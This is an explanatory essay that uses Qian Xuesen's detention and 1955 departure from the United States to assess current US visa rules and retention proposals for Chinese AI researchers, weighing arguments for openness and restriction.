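# Qian Xuesen's removal from the United States as an argument about visas for Chinese AI researchers

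## What happened to Qian Xuesen, and which US visa rules his case is cited against

Qian Xuesen (1911–2009; older sources spell the name Tsien Hsue-shen) was a Chinese aerospace engineer who worked in the United States for most of two decades and then ran China's missile programme. He trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US Air Force. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a communist and revoked his security clearance. It refused to let him leave the country until 1955, when he went to China.

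Americans who oppose limits on Chinese students and scientists often cite Qian Xuesen. They argue that restricting or harassing Chinese researchers today repeats the mistake made with Qian, because it drives gifted people away to work for a rival. Most people who make this argument, the Qian comparison, are talking about science in general, but some now apply it to artificial intelligence, where many leading researchers earned their first degrees in China. The strength of the comparison depends partly on what the government did to Qian and partly on what current visa rules do, and popular retellings are imprecise about both.

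### Fifteen years in American rocketry

Qian arrived in the United States in 1935 on a Boxer Indemnity scholarship, funded by reparations that China owed the country after the Boxer uprising of 1900. He took a master's degree at MIT, where he struggled with the long hours of wind-tunnel testing, according to the historian Shellen Wu in *Tensions of the Endless Frontier*. Caltech suited him better. He worked there under Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian-born specialist in aerodynamics, and finished a doctorate in 1939. He also joined a group of students nicknamed the "Suicide Squad" on campus because their rocket experiments were so dangerous. In 1943 Qian and two others from the group drafted the first document to use the name Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

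By then he had a security clearance, which the government had given him in 1942 to work on secret military projects. In 1945 he went to Germany with the rank of colonel to question German rocket scientists, including Wernher von Braun. After the war he taught at MIT, married in Shanghai in 1947, and returned to Caltech in 1949 to direct its new jet propulsion centre. He also applied for US citizenship that year (his wife later denied this, but both Wu and the textbook discussed below accept that he did).

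Wu adds that Qian took part in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. This is probably wrong, or at best a loose use of the name. *An Immigrant Scientist Encounters the Anti-Communist Crusade*, from the US history textbook The American Promise, doesn't mention it, and Qian's known wartime posts all concerned rockets and high-speed flight. Unless a document places him in the bomb programme, the claim doesn't belong in the story. The story doesn't need it, because he had clearance for top secret research and knew a great deal about American missiles.

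### Detention and removal, 1950 to 1955

On 6 June 1950 the Army revoked Qian's clearance, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) questioned him about a group he had socialised with in the 1930s, which it believed was a Communist Party cell. Qian denied taking part in any communist activity. He was proud and deeply insulted, and within two weeks he announced that he would resign from Caltech and return to China, although Caltech officials begged him to stay.

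The government then stopped him. A packing company told US Customs that some papers in his luggage were marked "Secret" and "Confidential". Officials seized the shipment and accused him of taking secret documents, though a later examination found nothing classified. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) arrested him and held him for two weeks.

The INS held a deportation hearing in Los Angeles on 15 November 1950. By Wu's account, it produced no conclusive evidence. Qian conceded that some social gatherings he went to in the late 1930s might have been communist meetings, but his name was not on any membership roll of the Communist Party of the United States. The INS nevertheless ruled on 26 April 1951 that he had been a member and was therefore subject to deportation.

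The government ordered Qian deported but would not let him leave, though people usually say simply that it "deported" him. The INS wanted him out of the country as an alleged communist, while the FBI wanted to keep him in it because he knew too much about classified work to be allowed near Beijing. In Wu's reading, the two agencies apparently never reconciled these aims. Qian had earlier tried to leave on his own, but now he fought the order to leave. He needed permission to travel outside Los Angeles County and could not return to secret research, and agents watched him and his family. He went on teaching and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*, a book on control systems that came out in 1954. Officials in Washington hoped that his knowledge of American weapons would become outdated in the meantime.

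Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Wu writes in one place of two years of house arrest and in another of three years in limbo, from 1951 to 1954. The usual figure of five years is correct for the time he could not leave the country, from his arrest in 1950 until the government lifted the travel ban in August 1955.

Diplomacy led to Qian's departure in 1955. About a hundred other Chinese students were stuck in the United States like Qian, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposed to President Eisenhower that the government exchange them for American prisoners held in China. In talks between the two countries' ambassadors, the Chinese side raised Qian by name. In September he sailed from Los Angeles on an ordinary passenger liner, and crossed into mainland China on 8 October.

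The American Promise states plainly that the United States deported Qian as part of a prisoner of war exchange. The evidence Wu sets out doesn't fully support that. Qian was certainly part of the bargaining over prisoners, but Dulles's memo is a proposal covering a whole group of people, not a record that the two governments agreed to trade Qian for anyone in particular. The popular version, in which China gave up eleven captured airmen for him, began as a rumour at the time.

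Dan Kimball was Under Secretary of the Navy when Qian came to him for help in the summer of 1950, and became Secretary of the Navy soon afterwards. In the best-known verdict on the affair, he called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did", and said that Qian was no more a communist than Kimball himself was, "and we forced him to go". In fact, the government spent far longer forcing Qian to stay than forcing him to go. Kimball was also judging a decision he had opposed, since he had wanted Qian to remain in the United States. A 1999 congressional report maintained that Qian had been a spy, though his defenders answered that it offered no evidence.

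Qian received a hero's welcome in China. In 1956 he became the first director of the Fifth Academy of the Ministry of National Defence, which was responsible for developing ballistic missiles. He was also the first director of the Institute of Mechanics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He led work on the Dongfeng missiles and later the satellite programme, though how much of this depended on him personally is a separate question. The United States had first accused him of belonging to a communist party in 1950, and he joined the Chinese Communist Party in 1958.

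### Proclamation 10043

The oldest of the rules now in dispute is Proclamation 10043, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 May 2020. It bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on F visas (for students) or J visas (for exchange visitors, including visiting researchers). In *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (2020), the White House said the Chinese authorities use some students as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property" for the benefit of the Chinese military.

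The bar applies to any Chinese national who receives money from a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, or who has ever worked, studied or done research at one. Past funding does not count. Nobody has to show that the applicant did anything wrong or worked on anything military.

The rule exempts undergraduates, US permanent residents, the spouses of citizens and permanent residents, and members of the US armed forces and their families. Officials can also admit anyone whose entry would serve the national interest or help law enforcement. The potentially broadest exemption is for people in fields that "would not contribute" to military-civil fusion, but the proclamation does not list these fields.

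Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and people between civilian and military institutions. Law and Border, an immigration law practice, notes that Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2014 and in 2017 took charge of the commission that runs it. The proclamation defines it differently, as actions by or for the Chinese state to "acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use. A consular officer couldn't tell from either definition whether a computer science department in Chengdu, for example, counts. The proclamation gives the Secretary of State sole discretion to decide.

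In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to estimate how many students the rule would affect. They had to guess at the government's criteria, which they thought it was unlikely ever to publish because a published list would be easy to get round. They assumed that the rule would mainly affect graduates of eleven civilian universities on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations subject to strict export controls. Seven of the eleven are the so-called Seven Sons of National Defence, universities under China's industry ministry with long-standing ties to the arms industry. The Chinese lists of relevant technologies were so broad that the researchers treated all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics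 (STEM) as covered, which includes AI.

On those assumptions, they estimated that the rule would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started STEM graduate programmes in the United States each year. They describe this as a low-confidence estimate.

Their main source was the employment reports that Chinese universities publish about their graduates. From these they counted 2,847 people who went straight from the eleven universities to further study in the United States in 2019. But four of the universities reported only how many graduates went abroad, not where they went. For those four, they assumed that 32 percent chose the United States, the average at the other seven. The four account for 1,353 of the 2,847, so nearly half of the count depends on that assumption. The count also misses anyone who worked for a year or two before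 applying, so the true number may be higher. A US government survey of new doctorates gives a firmer but narrower figure. Of 5,624 Chinese citizens who had a first degree from China and received a US doctorate in 2017, 546, or about 10 percent, had earned their first degree at one of the eleven universities.

These figures depend on how officials define support for military-civil fusion. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that the number would be much larger if the definition covered elite institutions such as Tsinghua or Peking University, as some people in Washington have urged. They could not estimate the effect on visiting researchers with J visas because they lacked data, which is a serious gap in a debate about research talent.

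By September 2020, within four months of the proclamation, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. As well as restricting new arrivals, the proclamation had told the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of people already in the United States who met its criteria. Officials maintained that the policy was "not designed to impact large numbers of people".

The proclamation stays in force until a president ends it, and Joe Biden did not end it. In 2024 The PIE News, which covers international education, reported on a Forbes interview with a doctoral student working on AI in transportation. She had been in the United States since 2018 and went home to see her family in her fifth year. She was then refused a visa to return, with Proclamation 10043 cited as the reason, and had to continue her course remotely. Because a visa is a permission to enter, a student can live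 in the United States for years and be affected by the rule only when returning from a trip abroad. The American Council on Education, which speaks for US universities, told The PIE News that it understood the number of such cases to be small.

The rule still appears to be in use, and its reach may be growing. On 10 June 2026 the Department of Defense published a new list of "Chinese military companies" that includes Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers. The list governs whom the department does business with and does not directly affect visas. But Law and Border's *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that consular officers may treat ties to a listed company as grounds for refusal under Proclamation 10043. This is a lawyer's forecast, but if it is right, a machine-learning student who interned at Alibaba could be refused a visa to attend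 an American university.

### The announcement of May 2025

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" visas held by students from China. He singled out people in "critical fields" and people connected to the Chinese Communist Party, but defined neither group. The Party has around 100 million members, so a great many Chinese students are connected to it through a parent or teacher, and "critical fields" could include anything from semiconductor physics to agricultural science. Two days later, *Trump's New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans' Core Values*, a statement by the San Francisco civil rights group Asian Law Caucus, objected that the government had disclosed neither the grounds nor the process for revocation, and that students were owed notice and a hearing.

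The number of people at risk was potentially very large: Open Doors, an annual survey of foreign students in the United States, counted about 277,000 from China in the 2023–24 academic year. That looks enormous beside CSET's 3,000 to 5,000, but the two figures measure different things. CSET was estimating how many new students the government would turn away each year. Revocation can reach everyone already enrolled. It is also the measure that comes closest to Qian's position in 1950, since he too was already in the country and at work when the government turned on him. (Nothing in it corresponds to the other half of his treatment. No current visa rule forbids a Chinese researcher to leave.)

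Trump softened this position within weeks, saying in June 2025, after trade talks with Beijing, that Chinese students were welcome at American universities. In August he spoke of letting in 600,000, far more than were then enrolled. The administration did revoke student visas in 2025, but from people of many nationalities and on various grounds, including their political views. There seems to be no official count of Chinese students who lost visas for Party ties or for their field of study, so the announcement is better evidence of what the government was willing to threaten than of what it did.

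### The H-1B fee and the fixed-stay rule

Two further measures apply to all nationalities and affect whether a foreign student can finish a degree and then stay to work.

The H-1B is the main temporary work visa for skilled employees, and a common next step for foreign students whom American companies want to hire. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new one. The fee had been between $2,000 and $5,000. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026), the order exempted renewals and foreign students already in the country, a group that many new H-1B holders come from. A Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford could therefore take a job at an AI company without the fee. A company hiring directly from Beijing would have to pay it, even for someone who had studied in the United States and gone home.

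In June 2026 a federal judge ruled the fee illegal and blocked the government from collecting it. Maurer's *Appeals Court Blocks $100,000 H-1B Fee for Now* (2026) reports that an appeals court declined on 24 July to suspend that ruling. On 18 September, with the appeal pending and the government still barred from collecting the fee, Trump extended the order in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). The extension runs to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

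The second measure concerned how long students may stay. Under the existing "duration of status" system, the government admits a student for as long as the course lasts, with no end date on the entry record. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a final rule to replace this with fixed periods. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* that DHS called the old system a loophole that let people remain "indefinitely without routine government oversight". DHS also cited more than 1.8 million student admissions in 2024, up over 11 percent in a year, and students who had stayed for decades.

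The Express Tribune's *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists* (2026) gives the main terms. Holders of F and J visas would get at most four years and would then have to apply for an extension. Graduate students could not transfer to another university or change their educational objective without authorisation. After finishing, a student would have 30 days to leave or find another status, down from 60. The only provision that singled out Chinese nationals limited Chinese journalists to stays of 90 days, compared with 240 for other foreign journalists. Still, an American doctorate commonly takes five or six years, so nearly every foreign doctoral student would have had to ask DHS for an extension to finish.

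The rule never took effect. It was due to start on 15 September 2026, according to Milliken (2026) in *Policy primer*, but a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked it the day before and struck it down entirely on 16 November. According to NAFSA (2026), the association of international educators and one of the plaintiffs, the judge found that DHS had not properly considered using its existing tracking system for foreign students as a less burdensome alternative, and that it had no statutory authority for the limits on transfers and changes of study. The government may appeal, but students remain under the old system unless a higher court intervenes.

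Of the four measures, only Proclamation 10043, now more than six years old, is both aimed at Chinese researchers and demonstrably keeping some of them out. Students may also respond to threats and blocked rules, not just to rules in force. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, cites federal data showing that new international enrolment fell by 17 percent in the 2025–26 academic year and graduate enrolment by 12 percent. Those figures cover students from every country, and AAU blames cuts in research funding and hostile rhetoric as well as the government's visa policies.

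## The case for openness: Qian as a warning against driving talent away

In 1966 China fired a Dongfeng-2 missile with a live nuclear warhead, which exploded on target in the Xinjiang desert. Soon afterwards the American journalists William Ryan and Sam Summerlin published *The China Cloud*, which blamed China's progress on McCarthyism, the hunt for suspected communists in which Qian lost his security clearance. They wrote that without the help of the US authorities, China's nuclear weapons and rockets "would not have been built until the late Seventies". Dunning (2024), who quotes the line in UnHerd, adds that they thought Qian might have stayed and become a leading figure in the American space programme if he had been treated better.

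They claimed that China would have had nuclear missiles anyway, but about ten years later. Nobody can check that estimate, and later writers have mostly dropped it and kept the moral. The textbook The American Promise sums it up in one sentence: the Red Scare "delivered a brilliant scientist to the nation's enemy".

### Who has used the comparison, and against what

In early 2017 President Trump banned travel from seven Muslim-majority countries. Peter W. Singer of the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded by telling Qian's story in Popular Science's *Take it from history*. China was not one of the seven countries, and Singer did not mention AI. In an interview for The World's *A US-trained scientist was deported, then became the 'father of Chinese rocketry'* (2017), he said the United States gave up one of the best scientific minds of the century and then "helped jump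 start" a Chinese missile and space programme that still rivals its own. Singer granted that few of the people shut out in 2017 would have Qian's impact, but wrote that this "doesn't matter", because each refusal would still be a lost opportunity. It does matter, because Qian's case is evidence of how much a country can lose by driving away one very rare person, and an ordinary lost opportunity is a much weaker reason to change a security policy.

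In June 2018 the US government limited Chinese graduate students in certain high-tech fields to one-year renewable visas. The Obama administration had allowed five years. Jenne, in *It's Not Rocket Science, Except When it is*, objected that targeting a particular nationality can backfire, and compared Qian's case to two more recent ones. The Justice Department had cleared Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, of espionage charges in 2015, but three years later she still could not return to work. It had also accused Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, of spying and then dropped the case. Neither of them went to work for China, so their cases are examples of injustice rather than of talent lost to a rival. Jenne's objection is partly moral and doesn't concern AI.

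The Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post applied the comparison with Qian to universities in its editorial *US university that sacked scientists needs diversity, not politics*. Emory University in Atlanta had dismissed the biologist Li Xiaojiang and his wife and colleague, Li Shihua, saying that they had not fully disclosed foreign funding and ties to China. The couple denied the allegation. Both were US citizens, so no visa rule applied to them, but four postdoctoral researchers in their laboratory lost their visas.

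Godkin, a graduate student at Texas A&M University, makes the most careful version of this argument in *Lingering Specters*, which opposes the Department of Homeland Security's September 2020 proposal for fixed stays for foreign students. The department revived the plan in Trump's second term. Godkin accepts that foreign governments exploit access to American universities, that China might have built its missiles without Qian, and that Qian belonged to Unit 122, a group made up largely of Caltech scientists and connected to the Communist Party. But Godkin argues that the affiliation was harmless, since there is hardly any evidence that Qian spied, and that the government hurt itself by punishing him for it. This argument holds up better than Dan Kimball's defence of Qian, which fails if Qian ever joined the Party. Godkin doesn't mention AI either.

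Dunning, who directs a British charity concerned with the country's ties to China, used the comparison to criticise the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against technology theft that ran from 2018 to 2022. Most of its cases, he writes, involved scientists who had failed to declare links to China when applying for American grants, and in one the FBI admitted to falsifying evidence. He mentions AI only briefly, as a field in which America now gains less from Chinese talent than it did. He wants Chinese scientists to stay in the West partly because he fears advanced technology in the hands of a dictatorship.

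In May 2025, Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke Chinese students' visas. Trivium China's *US to "aggressively" revoke Chinese student visas* (2025), a research firm's briefing, opened with "Qian Xuesen, we meet again" and said Beijing was "probably chuffed" to see talent sent its way. Kathleen Kingsbury also drew the parallel that year in The New York Times. Trivium's briefing did not mention AI, whereas China in Space's newsletter essay *America Produces More Qian Xuesens* listed it first among the fields likely to suffer and asked readers to imagine what "up to 280,000 Qian Xuesens" could do for China. But 280,000 is roughly the number of all Chinese students in the United States, including undergraduates in every subject, and Qian is worth citing only because he was so unlike most students.

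AI companies and members of Congress have more influence over visas than essayists do, but they don't seem to have compared Chinese AI researchers' situation to Qian's in any prominent statement.

### The argument in four steps

Most of these writers tell the story and leave the reasoning implicit. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. A few exceptional researchers account for much of a country's progress in a technology.
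2. When a country pushes one of them out to its rival, it loses that person's work and the rival gains it.
3. Official suspicion pushes out loyal people as well as disloyal ones.
4. The harm appears years later, when nobody can undo it.

The AI industry behaves as if a few people matter greatly. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, cites nine-figure pay packages for top researchers. He also notes that six of the eight people who introduced the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, were born outside the United States. His other example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did well with fairly modest computing resources. He thinks its main advantage was arguably its staff.

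Losing a researcher to China counts double because what matters is how far the United States is ahead of China. Suppose a researcher adds one unit of progress a year wherever she works. If she moves from California to Toronto, the American lead over China shrinks by one unit. If she moves to Beijing, it shrinks by two, because the United States loses a unit and China gains one. The same is true of a student who would have worked in America but is refused a visa and works in China instead. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, apparently saw Qian's return this way. According to Dunning, he said that winning Qian back alone had made the talks with the Americans worthwhile.

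Counting a researcher's move to China twice, as a loss to the United States and a gain to China, assumes that she is equally useful in both places. Qian may well have been more useful to China, which had almost no rocket engineers, than to the United States, which had von Braun and his team. An AI researcher who joins a large, well-staffed laboratory in Beijing could easily be less useful there than Qian was. Open publication also weakens the case for counting the move twice, since both countries can use published results.

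Caleb Watney has proposed the reverse of Qian's removal: using skilled immigration to draw China's best people to America. The economics writer Noah Smith replied in *Can we actually "brain-drain" China?*, on his blog Noahpinion, that the United States cannot drain China in this way, though it would gain economically and morally from letting them in. If Smith is right, admitting them would still benefit America but would do little damage to China.

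The spring of 2025 offers a good example of suspicion. *How to Lose a Tech War*, an article by Shen and the founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, first published in The Washington Post, reports that about 1,400 foreign students and scholars lost their visas or their exchange records in a month. Some had done nothing worse than get a traffic ticket that a court later dismissed. If people can't tell what will get them expelled, obeying the rules doesn't protect them. Suspicion also creates a selection problem, because an honest researcher with job offers in three countries has little reason to put up with interrogation, while a spy has a strong reason to stay.

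That is plausible but unmeasured. The closest evidence is a survey, cited by Kraus, of foreign students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in the United States. Eighteen percent said they would "definitely" not have chosen America if student stays were limited to four years, and another 31 percent said "probably" not. But saying so in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act on it, and the respondents came from many countries. Yu (2023), in *Beijing briefing*, lists high Chinese salaries alongside suspicion as an influence on people's decisions, and thinks that Beijing's isolationism discourages returnees.

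Qian told a reporter as he left that he did not plan to come back, and he never did. The consequences of his departure took years to appear. China tested a nuclear missile eleven years after he left and launched its first satellite after fifteen. Godkin also credits Qian's work with leading to the "Silkworm" missiles used against American naval forces in the Gulf War of 1991. By then the officials responsible for his removal had long since left office. A theft of secrets, by contrast, can embarrass a government within weeks, so officials have a reason to worry more about spies than about departures.

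### Proposals for keeping AI researchers

The people who draft immigration proposals for AI make much the same argument without Qian. *Blueprint for Action* (2021), from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body, urged the government to let more AI talent enter and stay. The most detailed plans now come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Its *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) makes eleven recommendations, which Oschinski and three co-authors first submitted to the government as advice for its AI Action Plan. Two of the four work at CSET.

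Most of the eleven would change how officials apply existing law. An employer who sponsors a worker for a green card (permanent residence) normally has to show first that no suitable American is available. The Labor Department waives this step for occupations on a shortage list called Schedule A, which covers nurses and physical therapists. If it added AI occupations, companies could skip this step for AI researchers too. The number of green cards would stay the same, so AI researchers would get some that would otherwise go to other applicants.

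The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of "extraordinary ability", with no annual limit. Consular officers have refused it to company founders who couldn't prove that they meant to go home eventually. The Institute for Progress wants the State Department to rewrite its rules so that a wish to settle no longer counts against an applicant. It also wants spouses to be allowed to work, and would let people renew work visas without leaving the country, as most did until 2004. Workers would then no longer risk getting stuck abroad after a family visit, but students still would.

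Extra green cards for science graduates would need an act of Congress. *The Immigration Advantage in the U.S.-China Strategic Contest for STEM Talent* (Neufeld, 2024) describes bills that would exempt vetted people with advanced STEM degrees from the annual limit. One passed the House of Representatives as part of what became the CHIPS and Science Act, but the final law left it out. To show what a green card can do, Neufeld cites a 1992 law that offered them to thousands of Chinese nationals after the Tiananmen Square massacre. Recipients were 24 percent less likely to take a university postdoc, which suggests that visa rules had been keeping some of them in academia.

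Neufeld's newest proposals, given to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in March 2026, would award H-1B visas to the highest-paid applicants and create a small pool of new green cards on the same principle. The government now weights the H-1B lottery by seniority within each occupation. Neufeld (2026) points out in *Keeping our Promises* that this favours a mid-career acupuncturist on $68,000 over an early-career paediatric surgeon on $260,000. AI companies would do very well out of Neufeld's changes, but university researchers might not, because they earn far less.

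Qian does not appear in the eleven recommendations or in Neufeld's essay and testimony. Neufeld's cautionary example is Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who trained at Caltech and MIT, could not get permission to stay, and later invented polar codes, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data that Huawei used in its 5G networks. Arikan is a weaker example than Qian. Neufeld wrote in his 2024 essay that Huawei recruited Arikan, but in his 2026 testimony he said, correctly, that Arikan returned to Turkey. Arikan joined a university in Ankara in 1987, three years before Congress set the visa limits that Neufeld blames in the testimony, and he published the codes openly, so American companies could have used them too.

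Neufeld's history contrasts how the United States and the Soviet Union treated German rocket scientists after the war. The United States gave its Germans clearances, citizenship and senior posts. By the early 1950s the Soviet Union had taken its Germans off advanced work, secluded them until their knowledge was out of date, and let them go. The United States was doing nearly the same to Qian in those years, a closer match that Neufeld doesn't remark on.

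### Fewer limits, or careful selection

Supporters of openness want different things. Jenne, Godkin and Shen mainly want the government to drop the broad restrictions and arbitrary revocations and let students come and stay as they did before. Kraus and Neufeld accept that some Chinese researchers may steal secrets and want to address that risk through screening. Kraus suggests that AI companies tighten their cybersecurity and vet the people they hire, perhaps with the government's help. Neufeld cites a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which found that cybercrime was the main route for stealing American trade secrets. The study also found no evidence that foreign-born scientists were more likely than native-born citizens to spy on weapons systems.

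Neufeld also wants the government to actively recruit foreign scientists. His plan, rebuilding.tech's *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*, is named after the programme that brought von Braun to America. A new Office of Talent Assessment would identify leading foreign researchers in fields such as AI, vet them with the intelligence agencies and offer green cards to 80 of them a year, plus their families. The eleven recommendations include a suggestion to look for candidates inside Chinese AI laboratories. Neufeld warns recruiters not to frighten people off with "a culture of suspicion".

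None of this would repeal Proclamation 10043. Another idea in the 2026 testimony, a conditional green card for researchers from allied countries, would exclude Chinese citizens altogether. Eighty green cards is also far fewer than the 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year whom CSET estimated the proclamation would block. Eighty might still be enough if a handful of people decide who leads in AI and if officials can identify them. The second condition is harder to meet, particularly when the candidates are young. The Institute for Progress's *The Talent Scout State* (2024) criticises the present system for favouring people with established careers, and Neufeld's 2025 paper for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group suggests that scouts approach winners of mathematics and science olympiads. A scout might well have passed over Qian, who was 23 when he came to America and struggled at MIT.

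## The case for restriction, and the objections to the comparison

Officials who favour restriction rarely discuss Qian. They argue from what they believe happens in American laboratories now, and some of them claim less than their critics suggest. Trump (2020) wrote in *Proclamation 10043* that the Chinese authorities use only "some" Chinese graduate students to collect technology, and that those with past ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, were "at high risk of being exploited or co-opted". On this view an honest student can be a risk, because Beijing can put pressure on her later.

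Jack Burnham gives a specific reason for the worry in *Escalating Science and Tech Rivalry* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. He points out that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence officials. He wants the government to revoke the visas of people credibly engaged in theft or connected to China's arms industry, and to restart the China Initiative. But he also warns against targeting students who pose no clear danger, because American AI firms rely heavily on researchers born in China. His position on those students is close to Kraus and Neufeld's.

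In March 2025, Representative Riley Moore of West Virginia introduced the Stop CCP VISAs Act (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party), which would deny every Chinese national a visa "for the purpose of conducting research or pursuing a course of study" (Adams, 2025, *W.Va. Lawmaker Aims to Ban Chinese Nationals From Student Visas*). Moore had argued in Newsweek that the only answer to such a pervasive threat was to "eliminate all opportunities for CCP spies" (quoted in Campus Reform, *Rep. Moore introduces bill to stop student visas to Chinese nationals*). He also said he did not remember "300,000 Soviets studying here during the Cold War".

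He is right that there weren't. But the Soviet Union did not let its students emigrate freely, so America had little chance of keeping them, whereas Chinese graduates can stay. On the day Moore introduced the bill, the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), an advocacy group, warned that it would damage the supply of talent. *Riley Moore*, a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no action beyond the bill's introduction.

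### Training as a transfer of capability

The fullest official case for restriction is the House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA*, published in September 2025. One university had told the committee that all its defence-funded work was "fundamental" research, meaning that it intended to publish the results anyway. The committee replied that publications are only part of the value. People inside a laboratory also see raw data, prototypes and unpatented discoveries, and they learn early where a field is heading. A student who goes home takes this knowledge with her, usually without breaking any law.

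The committee's historical example is the Soviet Union, which trained large numbers of Chinese students and technicians in the 1950s. Many of them later worked on "Two Bombs, One Satellite", China's programme for nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. An American example would have supported the committee's case better. In 1999 the Chinese government gave medals to 23 scientists for their work on that programme. Ten of them had studied at American universities and only one at a Soviet university. Most of the ten had returned to China by about 1950 without being expelled.

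Qian's career can also be used to argue against admitting people, not only against expelling them. He learned much of what he later used in China from MIT, Caltech and the Air Force. If the United States had turned him away in 1935, China would have had a promising young engineer with a Shanghai degree and no experience with rockets.

Supporters of openness can reasonably reply that Qian meant to stay. He applied for citizenship in 1949, and China benefited from his training because the US government turned against him. Refusing him a visa in 1935 would also have deprived America of fifteen years of his work, including his wartime work.

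How far the committee's argument holds for students in general depends on how many stay. Suppose, as before, that a researcher adds one unit of progress a year wherever she works, and that an American doctorate adds a further *t* units. If the United States refuses a student, she works in China and adds one unit there. If it admits her and she stays, the American lead is 2 + *t* units larger than if it had refused her. If she goes home afterwards, the lead is *t* units smaller than if it had refused her. When a share *s* of students stay, admission helps the American lead if *s*(2 + *t*) > (1 − *s*)*t*.

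Admitting students always helps the United States relative to China if at least half of them stay, however valuable the training. If only a fifth stay, admission does harm once the training raises a researcher's output by more than two-thirds. This calculation leaves out theft and assumes that a refused student ends up in China rather than in Canada or Britain. But it shows why the two sides should be arguing about stay rates (the share of foreign graduates still in the country some years later) as well as spying.

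The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the government to go much further than present policy and deny visas to anyone affiliated with any of 58 universities that a Chinese defence agency helps to run. The list includes Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, so the proposal is close to the wide definition of military-civil fusion that Zwetsloot and colleagues warned would affect far more students. The committee also wants to refuse visas to people affiliated with Baidu or Tencent, apply extra scrutiny to graduate applicants in AI, and bar all Chinese nationals from working in government-supported laboratories.

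The committee's evidence is mostly about where students came from. At each of the six universities it investigated, it found people who had studied at Chinese military or defence research universities, and it concluded that the Biden administration had failed to enforce Proclamation 10043. That doesn't quite follow, since some of these people may have arrived before June 2020 or worked in exempt fields. At one university, federal grants or contracts paid 402 Chinese graduate employees, more than three-quarters of them in engineering and science. The committee sees this as a subsidy to a rival, but it is also a sign of how much American research Chinese students carry out.

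### Theft and undisclosed ties

The two cases FDD cites are less alarming than its general argument. In one, a student allegedly flew drones over a shipyard in Virginia. In the other, five students allegedly spied on a military site in Michigan, though prosecutors charged them with misleading investigators, not espionage. The cases involved six people, in a country with about 277,000 Chinese students, and neither had to do with AI.

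The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google as an engineer. He copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly involved with technology firms in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Proclamation 10043 would not have stopped him from taking the job, because it applies only to students and visiting researchers.

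Joint research is another worry. In a separate September 2025 report, House Republicans on the same committee found that the Pentagon had funded hundreds of projects involving Chinese universities and defence-linked institutes over two years, according to AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. A visa rule would do little about this either, because a partner in China can collaborate without travelling.

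Prosecutors have had a poor record in cases against academics. During the China Initiative they investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged 24, according to Kang, in *Visa Restrictions and the Scrutiny of Chinese Scholars in the United States*. They dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. They also dropped visa fraud charges against five researchers accused of hiding ties to the PLA. Shellen Wu writes that none of the cases involved the transfer of cutting-edge AI. Kang reports that the initiative did secure convictions, mostly for economic espionage, trade-secret theft and fraud, so the historian Meredith Oyen goes too far when she writes in Asia Times that it secured none for wrongdoing.

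Undisclosed ties are more common than theft. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, reported in 2024 that 87.7 percent of the cases it had investigated involved undisclosed affiliations, and that only 2.6 percent ended without a finding of violation. Kang thinks the low second figure suggests that the process gave scientists little chance to clear themselves. It may equally mean that the agency opened cases only where it already had good evidence. Failing to declare a post in Wuhan is very different from handing over secrets, and the people investigated were established scientists rather than newly arrived students.

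Broad visa bans therefore exclude few thieves. Supporters of a ban can fairly answer that prosecutors see only the crimes that are detected, and that the committee mainly fears what researchers learn legally. But that answer means they can't rely on spy cases to justify the ban.

### Did China's missiles depend on Qian?

Ryan and Summerlin thought that American mistakes had given China nuclear missiles about ten years early. China had little to build on in 1955. According to Day's *A dragon in winter*, Qian had to teach students the basics of aeronautical engineering before he could start a missile programme.

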